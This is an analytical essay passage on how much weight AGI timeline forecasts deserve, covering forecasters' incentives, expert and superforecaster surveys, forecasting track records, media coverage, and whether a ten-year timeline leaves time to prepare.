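Karpathy based his ten-year forecast on intuition, and Sutskever never explained how he chose his range of 5 to 20 years. Nobody can check these forecasts the way they could check a calculation, so anyone who repeats them is largely trusting the person who made them. How much weight they deserve therefore depends partly on what these people could still see after leaving the labs, what they stood to gain, and whether technical experts forecast AI any better than other people do.

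### What changes when someone leaves a lab

Some of what people learn at a lab stays true for a long time. Karpathy's failed web agent and his years at Tesla still contribute to his caution, and someone who had only read about these experiences could underestimate them.

Knowledge of what the newest models can do goes out of date much faster. Karpathy's complaint about coding agents lasted about two months. He didn't need to be at a lab to revise it, because anyone could buy the agents. But labs use their models for a while before releasing them, so former staff see the newest ones late. When a technology is improving quickly, people relying on old knowledge usually underestimate it, so their timelines are probably too long more often than too short. A timeline can also be too short if someone leaves a lab believing that a breakthrough is close and never hears that it failed.

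Former staff can usually speak more freely than current staff. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose his equity in the company so that he could criticise it. By his own forecast, those shares might soon have been worth a great deal. His willingness to give them up is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecast was right.

Former staff are also an unrepresentative sample of people who have worked at labs. Someone who expects AGI in two years and looks forward to it has a strong reason to stay. Those who leave and speak out are more likely to think the lab is using the wrong method or moving dangerously fast.

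### Who gains from which forecast?

| Forecaster | Position | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Executive chairman of AMI Labs, which works on world models | Language models fall short |
| Sutskever | Founder of Safe Superintelligence, which is looking for new ideas | Language models fall short |
| Silver | Founder of Ineffable Intelligence, which avoids human data | Language models fall short |
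| Chollet | Co-founder of Ndea, which combines neural networks with program search | Language models fall short |
| Aschenbrenner | Runs an investment fund that gains from AI growth | Fast progress |
| Kokotajlo | Leads AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027* | Fast progress, for his reputation |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Founder of an education company | Unclear |
| Karpathy, since May 2026 | Works at Anthropic | Fast progress with language models |

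Karpathy's interest in October 2025 is the hardest to identify. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026) confirms that his start-up focused on AI and education. People might pay more for education either because they expect their skills to stay useful for many years or because they fear AI is about to overtake them.

Karpathy believes that the need to raise funds has pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), wrote that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, compared listening to AI executives about AGI with listening to tobacco executives about tobacco.

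Fundraising can't be the whole explanation, because Kokotajlo arrived at similar dates with no product to sell. The fundraising incentive also applies to both sides, since LeCun's company raised over $1 billion on the claim that the labs are using the wrong method.

A forecaster's vested interest is a good reason to check their argument, but it can't show that the argument is wrong. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors fails if agents can recover from their mistakes, whether or not he has a company. An interest matters more when someone gives a number without an argument, because there is little to check except the person.

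LeCun, Silver and Chollet published their objections before they started their companies, and Aschenbrenner wrote his essay before he started his fund, so they seem to have put their careers behind things they already believed. Their interests may have more effect from now on, by making it harder for them to change their minds. Karpathy, who had no company that depended on his forecast, dropped his complaint about coding agents within months, while LeCun's position has barely moved. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and LeCun may have kept his position because he thinks the new evidence doesn't affect his argument.

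### What do people outside the labs expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the forecasts were far more conservative than lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

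*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. Under the institute's demanding definition, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

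Headlines tend to omit the condition, which makes these dates sound earlier than they are. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the expert's figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. The overall chance by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

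Even so, the panel doesn't clearly contradict Karpathy, because the intern-level AI he describes doesn't have to beat nine out of ten professionals at anything. The same experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median date for the same milestone was 2028.

Other groups gave very different dates, partly because they answered different questions.

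| Group | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

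The AI Impacts results are a reason for caution about all such surveys, because the answers depend heavily on whether people are thinking about tasks or jobs. If machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably also do every occupation, yet the date given for occupations is 69 years later.

*Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought, includes a graph of the average AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. Over five years, the average fell from about 50 years away to about 5. Some of that change was a sensible response to evidence, but its size suggests that the forecast may change again.

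The best-known survey on scaling current approaches appears in AAAI (2025), a study of AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published that March. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up these approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that about two-thirds of them were academics. Academics have an interest too, since few universities can afford to train a frontier model.

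This supports only a weak version of the method claim. The question was about current AI approaches in general and whether scaling them up would be enough. Karpathy could have answered "unlikely" because he thinks continual learning is missing, and still expect the labs to add it to a language model.

### Are experts better at forecasting AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

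| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so less. This is the clearest sign that technical knowledge helps. It is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Across every subject in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred, so they weren't pessimistic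 about technology in general.

The institute's newer panel has also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems, so the jump is less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

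In a spring 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

If the panel keeps underestimating progress over one year, its date of 2050 is probably too late. But tests are easier to extrapolate than jobs, as a survey of 421 mostly junior forecasters suggests. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the group's median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The group did much worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion when they actually reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans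 to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

People in that survey with timelines beyond 2030 did slightly better than those with shorter ones, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline if they don't think the scores measure what matters. A good forecast for next year is therefore weak evidence for trusting the same person's forecast for 2035.

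A related problem with public scorecards is that few of the predictions they track have been settled. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled only 5 of 12. The one hit was the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Hinton's about radiologists.

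All four misses predicted change too soon, and all came from people who knew a lot about AI. But the first misses in a ledger like this will tend to be short-term forecasts, because they can be checked sooner. A forecast made in 2025 that something will happen that year can be proved wrong by January. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI was at least a decade away, so the ledger lists his prediction as pending, and it can't be confirmed until 2034.

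Hinton's prediction, which Karpathy also mentioned to Patel, shows how much a forecast's grade depends on what the grader measures. In 2016 Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and said people should stop training radiologists. The ledger's grade was based on employment, and the number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase makes his advice wrong, but it doesn't settle how well the programs read images, which was the part he was an expert on. Karpathy's lab experience might similarly help him judge what an agent will be able to do in 2035, but not how many employers will be using one.

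None of these records measures former lab staff as a group. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, one speaker proposes testing views too broad for a yes-or-no question by having each side list in advance what it expects to see across many indicators. People would later judge whose expectations better matched what happened. This method would suit the dispute between Karpathy and Kokotajlo, though the judges could disagree about what counts as a match.

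### How people used the skeptical forecasts

Investors and commentators quickly tied Karpathy's interview to talk of an AI bubble. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quotes the head of a prediction-market company, who wrote that if the interview didn't pop the bubble, nothing would. The podcast host John Coogan described "whiplash" in the technology world, because Sutton had called language models a dead end only weeks earlier.

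Karpathy, who hadn't said there was a bubble, told Patel he wasn't sure that companies were building too many data centres, and he expected people to "gobble up" the new capacity. That is consistent with his forecast that agents will take ten years to perfect, if they are useful throughout that time. Taking ten years could still ruin a company that had borrowed money expecting it to take three, so investors had some reason to care about the timeline.

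Media coverage also exaggerated the AAAI survey's findings. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reported them under a headline about a "dead end", although a method that is insufficient by itself can still be part of what works. Skeptics similarly overstated an MIT study, citing it as evidence that 95% of companies' AI pilots had failed. According to Understanding AI, that figure was for custom business tools, and pilots with general models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time.

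Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has watched coverage of AI swing back and forth for years. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, she recalls 2022 headlines about deep learning hitting a wall, which appeared at almost the same time as ChatGPT.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that many ministers will choose whichever expert suits them once they hear how much the experts disagree. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. A minister who doesn't want to regulate AI could use Karpathy's ten-year forecast in the same way.

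### Is ten years a long time?

Toner (2025) argues in *Rising Tide* that policymakers who treat a ten-year forecast as a reason to wait are misreading it. She points out that before ChatGPT, people who argued for "short" timelines meant that very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30. She mentions a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue for a more than 10% chance by 2036. People now call Karpathy a skeptic, though his central estimate is about a year before 2036.

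The work that people wanted to start early included research on AI safety, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security so that rivals couldn't steal the most advanced ones. They thought this work could take years or decades, and a ten-year forecast doesn't shorten it.

Ord gives examples of what can be done in a decade. He thinks a book takes about five years from planning to influence. Ten years ago, he met the researcher Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field Ord had never heard of, called AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Karpathy's timeline would therefore leave enough time to build roughly one such field, if people started now.

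One reader of Toner's post objected that timelines had shortened only among the technology people she knows, and said that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them. This objection limits Toner's claim about what experts believe, but it doesn't reduce how long preparation takes.

Ord thinks planners should prepare for a wide range of timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. Early in 2026, even Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work ran from 2027 to after 2050, though he has since moved his forecasts earlier. Each man gives some weight to the other's dates, so a plan that works only in 2028 or only in 2038 would be risky by either man's estimate.

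A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* accepted much of this but thought most people should still concentrate on the early dates, arguing that those scenarios are more dangerous and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. This is a reasonable way for one person to choose a project, but a government has enough staff to prepare for both early and late dates. Ord told Wiblin in a 2026 interview that governments should protect themselves against AI that arrives early while also building the treaties and institutions that take many years.
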